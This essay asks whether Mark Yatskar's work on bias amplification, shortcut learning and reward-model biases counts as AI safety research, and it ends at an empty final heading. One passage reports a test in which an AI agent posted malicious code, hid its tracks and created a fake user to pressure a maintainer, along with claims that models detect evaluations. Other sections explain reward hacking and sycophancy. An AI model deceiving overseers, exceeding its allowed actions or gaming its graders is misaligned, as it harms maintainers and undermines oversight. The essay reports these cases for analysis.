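# Mark Yatskar's research on bias and interpretability, and whether it counts as AI safety work

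## What Yatskar says the work is for, and what "AI safety" means

Mark Yatskar is a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies how machine learning systems take on human biases and how to build systems whose reasons people can read. He did his doctorate at the University of Washington under Luke Zettlemoyer and Ali Farhadi, then spent several years with the computer vision team at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. On his homepage, Yatskar says his research spans language processing, computer vision and fairness. His work on how models amplify gender bias won a best paper award at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. Simonite (2017) covered the subject for Wired in *Machines Taught by Photos to Learn a Sexist View of Women*.

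People disagree about whether such work belongs to AI safety, and the disagreement involves a few basic ideas. Developers train a machine learning model instead of writing its rules by hand. They collect many examples, called training data, and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the answers in those examples. The model can pick up any pattern that helps it match the answers, including patterns the developers never noticed. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Interpretability research tries to help people understand how a model gets from input to output. Yatskar mostly works on interpretability by design, which means building a model so that its decision passes through steps a person can read, instead of explaining the decision afterwards.

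### Yatskar's stated aims

Yatskar's fullest account of his aims is *Research Statement*, an undated document whose newest references are from 2024. He starts from the goal of building intelligent machines that people can work with in many different settings, rather than from danger. He proposes to do this by tying a machine's behavior closely to what people can express in language. He writes that this can create representations that are "auditable and debuggable", and so models that are more reliable and "more ethical to deploy". His main example is KnoBo, a medical image classifier that has to reason with factors from the medical literature. He adds that his lab's approaches can form the basis of "safer model behavior" in a broader range of environments.

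Yatskar is concerned about concrete dangers, such as a model that bases its reading of a chest X-ray partly on the patient's race or sex, or one that works in the hospital that supplied its training data but fails in the next. He also writes that his group has found ways to predict "catastrophic failures in models". He explains that models adopt shortcuts, or rules of thumb, that result in "biased or incorrect predictions", so "catastrophic" here refers to badly wrong answers rather than human extinction, which the phrase might suggest out of context.

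On the homepage, Yatskar traces unfairness and unreliability to the same source. The people who collect the data, label it and design the model may each bias the system without knowing it. The resulting model can fail when the data shifts, or fall back on gender when it is uncertain. By his own account, then, his work on fairness and his work on robustness are part of one project about the biases models pick up from people.

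In his research statement, Yatskar also suspects that people adopt language models despite researchers' warnings partly because researchers study different uses from the ones people have in mind. For the ExpertQA benchmark, his group asked 484 specialists in 32 fields to write questions from their own work and then judge the models' answers. The specialists found the answers already largely useful but thought their sources were unreliable. Yatskar argues that in medicine and law, false information of this kind can do damage well beyond the person who asked.

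He also planned research on preference data. Developers collect this data by asking people which of two responses is better, then use it to train language models. Earlier research had found that such data favors long responses, and Yatskar expected many other biases. He observed that models seem both overconfident and vague, and suspected that checking such answers takes more effort than raters can spare. His group has since published a study of biases in preference models, which make these judgments in place of people.

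The University of Pennsylvania's speaker biography, *Mark Yatskar, PhD*, is consistent with this. It lists a talk in a session on predictive health systems, "From Papers to Predictions: Making PubMed Actionable for Medical AI Systems" (PubMed is a public index of medical research). None of these documents contains a statement on existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control) or on the debate over which harms should come first. Their absence doesn't reveal his opinion, since someone who dismisses existential risk and someone who worries about it a great deal could both have written these documents.

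### Present harms and loss of control

The quarrel became very public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training their most powerful systems. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reprints the letter's central questions, including whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". The signatories wanted developers to wait until they had good reason to be confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable.

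The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots", and four of that paper's authors objected. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present" and follow from the acts of the people and corporations that deploy automated systems, so regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes the four agreeing with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, which they had themselves made in 2021. But they complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring "active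 harms right now" is a privilege that some people do not have.

This reply contains two claims. The first is that people whom AI already hurts should not get lower priority than hypothetical victims. The second is that talk of powerful digital minds shifts blame to the machine and draws attention away from the company that built and sold it.

Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI, now heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". His argument starts from how developers train models, in particular with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique he helped to invent. People rate a model's answers. Developers usually fit a reward model to the ratings, so that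 it can score any new answer, and then train the original model to raise that score. But the score only stands in for helpfulness, and where the two differ, training pushes the model toward the score. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score in ways the designers did not want.

Field paraphrases Christiano as saying that AI systems are learning to game the grading as they grow more complex. His example came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software platform GitHub to complete a task. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid its tracks and set up a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) also reports Christiano's remark that systems can notice when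 someone is testing them and are already adjusting to what they think the evaluator wants. If so, good test results are weaker evidence than they appear to be.

In an interview a few days later (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano put the risk of a takeover within a year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow. By Patel's summary, he thinks that repairing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. His takeover estimate is one well-placed expert's judgment. The GitHub incident is good evidence that a capable agent will sometimes deceive people to finish a task, but much weaker evidence for any particular probability of takeover.

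The two arguments are compatible, since a hiring system can treat women unfairly today while a laboratory trains something it cannot control next year. The camps compete for attention, money and influence over regulators. The line between present and future harms has also become harder to draw than it was in 2023, when the Stochastic Parrots authors could describe powerful digital minds as imagined. An agent that invents a false witness to wear down a software maintainer is clearly a present harm. A developer built that agent and an institute chose to run it, so the point about responsibility still holds.

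The two concerns also overlap when people grade answers. If raters reward confident, vague answers because they are tedious to check, a model trained on those ratings will learn to produce them, gaming its graders without planning to. Yatskar presents this as a question about human bias in data collection and does not mention loss of control. The link to Christiano's worry is an inference from this mechanism.

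### Three definitions of safety work

People in this dispute define safety research differently. The broadest definition comes from the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025). In *What Is AI Safety?*, they count a project as AI safety research if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Studies of gender bias and studies of AI and bioterrorism both qualify. Work that seeks justice for people AI has already harmed does not, nor does work that explains a model's decision only because people deserve an explanation, since these have different goals.

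The test for AI safety work is the aim of the research, so Yatskar's own words matter. His research statement includes the aims "more ethical to deploy" and "safer model behavior", along with a good deal about making machines see better and do more. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also list new model designs with properties such as transparency among the ways to prevent harm, and that is a fair description of KnoBo.

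They offer two arguments for drawing the boundary so widely. The first is that the harms have common causes. A language model produces hate speech and instructions for making bombs for the same reason, which is that its training text contained such material, and researchers who study only the bomb instructions will miss this. This is a good argument, and it applies directly to research on what models absorb from data. The second is that a community that ranks projects purely by how much harm they prevent will prevent more harm than one that first excludes every project on present harms. This is true almost by construction, but it does not show that a real community that adopts the broad label will rank its projects well. The two philosophers also respond to the worry that catastrophic risks would be neglected. They say that research on those risks would keep its priority wherever it earned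 it, though they suspect it would not rank above work on present harms.

Published research on AI safety looks broad. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work, followed up the citations of 11 influential papers, and sorted the resulting 383 papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the second largest with a lack of monitoring. This second group included interpretability work. Another group dealt with domain shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. The smallest group, on undesirable behavior, held the few papers that discuss existential risk directly. Some of this pattern comes from how the search was done. The safety terms were variants of "safe", "robust" and "align", so the search picked up papers on robustness easily. It had no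 term for bias or fairness, and bias is not one of the eight types. The review also left out online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of catastrophic risk takes place. The review therefore supports counting interpretability and domain shift as safety topics, but gives less support for counting gender bias.

Many researchers define AI safety more narrowly, as work that reduces the risk of catastrophe or of losing control of AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe this usage in order to criticize it. They point out that, under this definition, an experiment on today's models counts only if we add the premise that its lessons will carry over to more powerful systems. Two teams could run much the same experiment, and only the team that wrote the premise into its introduction would have done safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this gatekeeping.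 A defender of the definition could reply that the premise needs an argument, since many lessons from small models do not carry over. Yatskar's research statement does not argue for it, so under this definition somebody else has to make the case for each of his results.

Governments draw such lines too. In February 2025 the United Kingdom renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. According to eWeek, the institute's stated goal at its launch in 2023 had been to explore all the risks, including social harms. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, insisted that its work would not change, but The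 Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports alarm from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. The new remit does not exactly match the catastrophic definition of AI safety, because it includes crimes such as fraud that do not threaten humanity, but it does include loss of control. Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025) records a ministerial statement, made ten days after the renaming, that risks may come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

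Under the third definition, research counts as safety work if it achieves something that ordinary progress would not have, whatever kind of harm it addresses. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) define AI safety as a set of research goals that can be separated, by measurement, from making models generally more capable. They use the title word to mean presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. To detect this, they collected the results of a set of language models, including 26 chat models, on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning. From these they computed the single dimension along which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models, and used each model's position on it as a capability score. Then they checked how closely the ranking of models by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation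 of 100% means the two rankings are identical and −100% means one reverses the other; they treated anything below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Stereotyped guesses when the text does not give the answer | −37.3% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Preference for stereotyped sentences | 28.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Differences between groups in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
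| Winogender | Linking pronouns to occupations | 75.6% |
| BBQ, disambiguated questions | The same questions when the text gives the answer | 76.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which answers people prefer | 62.1% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation quality, as a proxy for human preference | 78.7% |

The first five rows concern bias and the last two alignment with human preferences. On the three tests that Ren and colleagues chose as their main measures of bias, more capable models were not reliably fairer, and on the ambiguous BBQ questions they tended to do somewhat worse. Research on this kind of bias therefore has a reasonable claim to be safety work under the separability definition. The case is weaker for the standard measures of alignment, which is awkward for anyone who considers alignment central to safety and bias a side issue. The choice of benchmark matters a great deal, though, because Winogender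 and the disambiguated BBQ questions mostly measure how well a model reads. Ren and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind for reporting the latter as a safety result.

These figures are for 2024 models, and the bias tests used only text, while much of Yatskar's work is on images. The result for ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that are hard for classifiers, is more relevant to him. Scores on it had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy, so a classifier that does better on unfamiliar pictures may just be a better classifier. Showing that it is also safer requires a comparison that holds general ability fixed. Ren and colleagues have no figure for interpretability because they left out transparency, which had no well-established benchmarks to test.

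## Bias amplification: how a model exaggerates its data

Yatskar's best-known fairness result is that image models linked gender to activities and objects more strongly than their training photographs did. This goes beyond the copying one would expect from a model trained on biased data, and researchers call it bias amplification. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which Yatskar co-authored, measured the effect and proposed a correction. It is the paper that won the award at EMNLP.

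The team used two collections of photographs, imSitu and MS-COCO. Each image in imSitu, which Yatskar had helped build, is labeled with a verb such as "cooking" and with who or what fills each role, including the agent (the person doing it). The team kept the 212 verbs that describe human activities. MS-COCO labels everyday objects but not gender, so the team took gender from the image captions and kept the 66 objects that often appeared with people. The model for each collection predicted gender together with the verb or the objects, so each prediction could influence the other.

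### The measure and the cooking example

The bias score is a share:

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

Here o is an output such as "cooking", g is a group such as women, and c(o, g) counts how often the two occur together. The sum runs over all groups g′. With two groups, a score above one half means that o occurs more often with g than with the other group.

Mean amplification compares the score in the training data, b\*, with the score in the model's predictions on new images, b̃:

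(1/|O|) Σ [b̃(o, g) − b\*(o, g)]

The sum covers only the pairs that already leaned toward g in training, and |O| is the number of verbs or objects. The result is the average rise in the share of the gender that was already more common.

In the imSitu training data, men fill 33% of the agent roles in cooking images and women fill 67%, a gap of 34 percentage points. In the model's predictions, men fill 16% and women 84%, so the gap doubles to 68 points. The women's score rises by about 0.17, which is the amount cooking adds to the sum. Most verbs changed less. On the development images, the average rise was 0.050, and fewer than half of the verbs showed any amplification. Heavily skewed verbs tended to change more. For example, men made up 87.8% of the agents for "tuning" in training and all of them in the predictions.

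Training a model for accuracy can be enough to produce this effect. Suppose 67 of 100 cooking images show women, matching the training ratio, but the images contain no visual clue to the cook's gender. If the model answers "woman" every time, it is right 67 times. If it answers "woman" at random 67% of the time, it reproduces the training ratio but is right only about 56 times. Training for accuracy therefore favors labeling every cook a woman. Real images do contain clues, so the effect is partial. As a simplified calculation, a model that recognized gender in about half the images and guessed "woman" in the rest would label roughly 16% of the cooks as men, which happens to match the figure Zhao and colleagues observed.

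### The correction and its limits

The correction changes how the model's scores are turned into answers, without retraining the model. For each verb, the men's share of predicted agents must fall within 0.05 of their share in the training data. Because this rule applies to ratios across many images, the algorithm works on the whole test set. It labels every image, calculates the ratios, penalizes the combinations that break a limit, and labels everything again, for up to 100 rounds. It doesn't use the true answers for the test images, but it relies on the test images being similar to the training images.

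On the test sets, mean amplification fell from 0.042 to 0.025 for verbs and from 0.040 to 0.021 for objects. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 24.14% to 24.01% on imSitu and from 45.40% to 45.38% on COCO. But 102 verbs and 16 objects still exceeded the limit, and in the cooking example the share of men rose only from 16% to 20%.

The algorithm balances gender only because its designers programmed it to count men and women, so any other attribute would also have to be specified in advance. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) points out that removing amplification only returns bias to the level in the training data, so a perfect correction would still show women doing two thirds of the cooking. The algorithm also worked less well where the initial bias was small. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the bias in those cases lay in the images themselves, which adjusting label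 totals cannot fix.

### Balancing the data does not remove it

An obvious alternative is to collect equal numbers of men and women for every label. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, which Yatskar also co-authored, using models most of which did not predict gender. The 2017 formula needs gender predictions, so they measured leakage instead, by training a second model, the attacker, to guess the gender of the person in an image from the first model's outputs alone. The attacker's data had equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would score 50%.

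Some leakage is unavoidable because the correct labels also hint at gender. For a fair comparison, the team added random errors to the correct labels until they were as inaccurate as the model, then had an attacker guess gender from those labels. Amplification is the difference between the two attackers' scores, in percentage points.

| Dataset and training | Gender guessed from model outputs | Gender guessed from equally inaccurate labels | Amplification |
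|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original data | 70.46% | 60.53% | 9.93 |
| COCO, balanced data | 63.22% | 52.85% | 10.37 |
| COCO, adversarial training | 64.92% | 60.35% | 4.57 |
| imSitu, original data | 76.93% | 56.46% | 20.47 |
| imSitu, balanced data | 74.83% | 53.20% | 21.63 |
| imSitu, adversarial training | 62.65% | 56.02% | 6.63 |

Balancing removed nearly all the gender information from the labels but did not change amplification. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a dataset can't be balanced for features nobody has labeled. Suppose a dataset shows equal numbers of men and women cooking, but children often appear in the cooking pictures and the labels don't mention them. The model may learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear more often with women across the whole dataset, the model will then predict cooking more often for pictures of women.

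They proposed adversarial training as a remedy. It adds a critic trained to predict gender from the classifier's internal representation of the image, and the classifier learns to do its task while making the critic fail. This cut amplification by more than half on COCO and by about two thirds on imSitu, and lowered F1, a standard accuracy score, by 1.2 and 2.3 points respectively. The 2017 correction didn't help on this test, where amplification went from 12.85 to 13.15.

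The absolute figures may be somewhat inflated because the attacker on the model was given graded scores, which can hold more information than the yes-or-no values given to the attacker on the labels. The comparison between balanced and unbalanced data used the same procedure for both, so the main finding is more reliable than the size of the gap.

### Criticism of the 2017 measure

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, reanalyzed the released COCO predictions and found that the 2017 formula can get the sign of a bias wrong. Men appear in 56% of the images with ovens, so the formula treats ovens as a male object. But COCO has about 2.5 times as many men as women, so ovens are actually linked with women. When the model labeled even fewer people near ovens as men, it strengthened the stereotype, but the formula showed a 0.10 decrease in bias.

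The formula also mixes two different errors. A model may wrongly predict a keyboard in a picture of a man, or wrongly predict a man in a picture of a keyboard. Zhao and colleagues had listed keyboards among the objects whose male bias grew. Wang and Russakovsky found that the model predicted too few keyboards in pictures of men and too many men in pictures of keyboards, so the increased bias came from the gender predictions. Their replacement measure scores the two errors separately and accounts for how common each group is. They add that an application can often avoid the second error by not predicting gender.

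Their most damaging result came from a simple adjustment. The COCO model predicted "man" for 75.6% of images when the true share was 71.2%. When they moved the cut-off for that prediction until the overall share was right, measured amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The elaborate correction had only reduced it to 0.021. Much of the COCO result was therefore a general lean toward "man" rather than dozens of separate stereotypes. I would not conclude from the 0.001 that the amplification was gone, however, because the formula averages rises and falls that can cancel out.

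Even a sound measure of amplification is little help in judging fairness when the data reflect an injustice. Wang and Russakovsky tested COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and found almost no amplification. Its false positive rate still differed widely between the two racial groups they compared.

### Amplification in generative models

The 2017 definition requires a known starting point, which researchers often lack for models that generate text or images. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used four generations of the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations. The share of men in successive generations was 77.0%, 77.3%, 81.0% and 70.1%. Scientists were 82% to 99% male, although women hold 48% of such jobs in the United States. Gupta and Brown call this difference amplification, but they compared the generated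 pictures with the workforce rather than the training pictures, which may have been just as skewed.

Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) warn against this substitution in *How I Met Your Bias*. They describe earlier work by Seshadri and colleagues, who did compare Stable Diffusion with its training data and traced much of the apparent amplification to a mismatch between detailed training captions and short test prompts. Some amplification remained after they allowed for this. In their own experiments, Roos and colleagues kept a trained model fixed and varied only the image-generation settings. When they raised the setting that makes a picture follow its prompt more closely, the same model went from less biased than its data to more biased, so amplification in such systems depends partly on settings chosen after training.

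Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, avoided the baseline problem by building the training data themselves. They took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers, and made 11 training sets in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained three open language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by five methods, which combined imitation of example answers with later training on preferences or rewards. On the questions covered in training, all five methods produced models that leaned further than the data toward whichever group had supplied more of the answers.

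This is the closest match in language models to the 2017 finding. The amplification remained when Liu and colleagues counted the full probabilities the models gave to each answer instead of only the top choice, so always picking the most likely answer cannot be the whole cause. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers followed the training mixture much more closely. Further imitation training on balanced data could remove an existing lean, but preference training on the same data left most of it in place. Yatskar's group looked for a similar over-reliance on training patterns in its study of preference models.

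It is still unclear how general the effect is. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) states that studies typically find stronger biases in models than in the training data and the people who produced it. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports more mixed results from ten models and three datasets. Models amplified bias in 15% to 44% of the effects measured, but they also weakened or reversed biases.

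### Resnik's argument that bias is built in

In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, the linguist Philip Resnik (2025) argues that harmful bias is inherent in these systems. Developers train a language model to give high probability to text that people have written. To do this well, the model has to capture the regularities behind that text, including people's prejudices.

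Resnik illustrates this with three statements about nurses. A nurse is, by definition, a healthcare worker. A nurse is likely to wear blue at work, which happens to be true and is harmless to use. A nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, which is also statistically true, but it would be wrong to assume that a woman in a dress at a party is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. A model learns all three as patterns of words, and predicting text gives it no basis for distinguishing them.

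Resnik argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback does not solve this problem, because it brings in the biases of a much smaller group of raters and deliberately keeps the model close to its original state to preserve what it has learned. He cites work by Hofmann and colleagues in which models described African Americans positively when asked directly but still showed prejudice against African American dialect. Resnik proposes building models that represent the stable meanings of words separately from what people happen to associate with them.

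Stephen Downes, who comments on research about learning and technology, replied that it is "not so clear" that models have no way to make this distinction. Reviewers raised the same objection, and Resnik conceded that the paper contains no proof, but insisted that anyone who disagrees needs better evidence than a model's answers to direct questions. *Dual Debiasing* (2025) describes a method meant to remove stereotypes from language models while keeping factual information about gender. If such methods work reliably, stereotypes and facts must be separable inside the model, though people would still have to decide which to remove.

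I find the argument convincing for text prediction alone, but less convincing for what developers do afterwards. It also explains why models inherit bias, while the 2017 finding is that they exaggerate it.

### Whether this is safety work

The two papers Yatskar co-wrote clearly count as AI safety work under the broad definition, which is based on a project's aim. The 2017 paper warns that wide use of such models could magnify stereotypes and offers a way to reduce the effect. There is less evidence that these biases harm people outside the laboratory. Resnik looked for systematic studies of real-world harm from language models and had trouble finding any.

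The definition based on catastrophe is harder for this work to meet. The models' designers rewarded accuracy, and as a result the models consistently exaggerated the gender patterns in their data. This is a small, measurable case of training producing behavior its designers did not intend, a problem that researchers who worry about loss of control also study. But an image classifier has no goals, and it cannot recognize a test or conceal its behavior. The remedies also require someone to know about the fault beforehand. The attacker in the 2018 study can detect clues that nobody labeled, such as the children in the kitchen, but only after a researcher has decided to look for gender. Neither paper argues that its lessons apply to more powerful systems.

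The case for counting this work as safety is stronger under the definition that separates safety from general capability. The 2017 correction reduced amplification with almost no change in accuracy, and adversarial training reduced it but slightly lowered accuracy, so neither was a capability gain. Ordinary progress might still reduce amplification. Wang and Russakovsky note that a perfectly accurate model would have none, because it would make no errors that could lean in either direction.

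## Shortcuts: from dataset bias to the models that grade other models

A classifier doesn't need the cook's gender to recognize cooking, so adversarial training can remove that information with little loss of accuracy. Other misleading clues are harder to remove because the task depends on them. In visual question answering, a model answers a written question about a picture, so developers cannot delete the question. But if "tennis" is the most common answer to training questions that begin "What sport", the model can score well using those two words without the picture. It has then learned a shortcut, a superficial pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails elsewhere.

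### Training around a known shortcut

In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) deal with this by giving the shortcut a model of its own. They first train a shortcut model that sees only the misleading clue. For picture questions, that is the type of question, such as "What color is". They then train the main model, which sees everything, while combining its predictions with those of the shortcut model:

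p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

Here p is the main model's probabilities for the possible answers, b is the shortcut model's probabilities, and p̂ is the combined prediction. Softmax turns a list of numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The formula multiplies the two models' probabilities for each answer and rescales the results. Training adjusts the main model until p̂ fits the correct answers. The researchers then discard the shortcut model and use the main model alone.

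Suppose there are two possible answers. The shortcut model gives 0.9 to one of them, and the main model gives 0.5 to each. Multiplying their probabilities gives 0.45 and 0.05, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1. Training reduces the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, so the push on the main model is proportional to the remaining error. That error is 0.1 when the shortcut is right and 0.9 when it is wrong, so one failure of the shortcut counts as much as nine successes. If the shortcut is right nine times out of ten, the pushes toward its answer and away from it cancel out. The main model then gains nothing by learning the shortcut and can improve only by finding other evidence, such as what the picture shows.

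Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the shortcut clue and the rest of the example carry no information about each other once the correct answer is known. This condition often fails. In one artificial test, the main model could detect when the shortcut was unreliable, and it learned to cancel out the shortcut model's prediction. When used alone, it then gave the shortcut's answer a probability of 22.5%, where an unbiased model would have given 33%. Clark and colleagues therefore multiplied log b by a learned weight, which lets the main model adjust the shortcut's influence on each example. Because the main model could then set the weight near zero and learn the shortcut itself, they added a penalty to discourage this.

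They tested these versions on picture questions whose usual answers differ between training and testing, and on reading questions with an added sentence designed to mislead. The reading scores are F1, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one.

| Training method | Picture questions, changed answers | Reading, misleading sentence | Reading, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
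| No correction | 39.18 | 42.54 | 80.61 |
| Plain product | 39.93 | 47.17 | 78.63 |
| Learned weight | 48.69 | 42.25 | 80.39 |
| Learned weight and penalty | 52.05 | 51.84 | 75.94 |

The 12- and 9-point gains that Clark and colleagues highlight both come from the last version. They chose the strength of its penalty using the test sets, which they acknowledge as an important caveat, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated. The plain product barely helped on picture questions. The best version also lost almost 5 points on ordinary reading questions, where the shortcut works. That loss at least shows that the method did not simply make the model more capable, which matters for the definition of safety work that separates it from capability work.

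### When nobody has named the shortcut

The 2019 method requires the researcher to know the shortcut in advance. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer removed that requirement in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020) by assuming that shortcuts are simpler than real solutions, so a weaker model will learn them. They train a small model and a large model together. Training reduces the error of the models' combined prediction plus a fifth of the small model's own error, which encourages the small model to learn the simple patterns. The large model learns what is left, and it alone makes the final predictions.

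The two models could still learn the same pattern. To prevent this, the researchers make each model give the best prediction it can from its own evidence. If both models use the same evidence, combining their predictions counts it twice and makes the result overconfident, so training tends to remove that evidence from one of them.

On questions about pictures with changed answers, accuracy rose from 57.65% to 68.44%, close to the 70.32% the team reached by specifying the shortcut in advance. These figures are higher than in 2019 partly because the main model was stronger. The method did less well on photographs of animals against misleading backgrounds, where accuracy on the hardest images rose from 78.42% to 80.01%, compared with 87.71% when the team specified the shortcut.

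Clark and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts may not be simple, but they expected complicated ones to cause less trouble because models would be less likely to learn them. The method also depends on a real difference in ability between the two models. When they used the same model in both roles, the results were often worse than with no correction, apparently because the model meant to learn the shortcuts had also learned the real task.

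Some shortcuts come from the people who write the training examples. *Cascading Biases* (Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar, 2022) recorded how 73 crowdworkers wrote 1,225 reading-comprehension questions, including how long they took and how much they copied from the text. Models that rely on shortcuts did better on questions by workers who showed more signs of low effort, and models trained on those workers' questions did worse on questions by other people.

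### What reward models prefer

People also produce the comparisons that developers use to train preference models, including reward models. Developers usually train a reward model so that the difference between two responses' scores predicts which one a person would choose:

P(response 1 preferred) = σ(s₁ − s₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the scores, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a 2-point lead gives about 88%. If the responses people choose tend to be longer, the reward model can fit their choices partly by giving points for length. A language model trained to raise its score can then pad its answers, which is a form of reward hacking.

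*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), from Yatskar's group, measured how much reward models rely on five such features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. The researchers used 100 questions for each feature. The language model GPT-4o rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites because comparing a rewrite with the original would have mixed the effect of the feature with the effect of GPT-4o's editing.

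Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which answer was better. The questions about vagueness required knowledge of language-processing research, so the authors judged those pairs themselves. The team then tested four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preferences, and three language models acting as judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than chance. People preferred the answer with more jargon in 20.9% of pairs, while the reward models preferred it in 47.5%. People preferred the longer answer in 33.7% of pairs, and the reward models preferred it in 60.1%. The language model judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

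Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how strongly preference for a response correlated with how much of a feature it had. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. To look for the cause, they examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data. When only one response used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

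A slight preference in the data may therefore have become a strong one in the reward models, much as the 2017 image models exaggerated the gender patterns in their training photographs. The evidence is less direct here, because the reward models learned from natural responses but were tested on artificially exaggerated ones. People also liked jargon less in the test pairs than in the training data. Some of the gap between the models' preferences and people's may come from these differences between training and test data.

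### Retraining on counterexamples

To correct the reward models, the team took training pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature. GPT-4o added the feature to the response that people had rejected, and the team retrained the reward models to prefer the response that people had chosen. They used 500 to 1,000 of these counterexamples for each feature.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
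|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average disagreement fell to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. But disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy and from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would explain, and the vagueness result relies on the authors' own judgments.

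Bharadwaj and colleagues explain the two increases as overcorrection. Before retraining, the reward models already chose sycophantic answers less often than people did, and structured answers about as often. Retraining them to penalize these features moved their choices further from people's. For sycophancy, that may not be a bad result. If people choose the flattering answer half the time, a reward model that chooses it less often could be better at evaluating answers.

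The paper cites an earlier study, which Yatskar co-wrote, that used this remedy. In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. The test sentences were similar to "The mechanic called the receptionist because she had found a fault in the car", where "she" is the mechanic. Three systems scored an average of 21.1 F1 points higher when the pronoun matched the stereotype for the occupation. The team added a copy of the training data with the genders swapped and reduced the bias in the word lists and word representations that the systems relied on. These changes cut a neural system's gap on the harder type of sentence from 27.2 points to 2.1.

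Swapping the genders in a sentence doesn't change its correct answer, so the system learns that gender is irrelevant. But the newer counterexamples always put the feature in the losing response, so the reward model learns that the feature is bad, which may explain the overcorrection.

### The link to alignment

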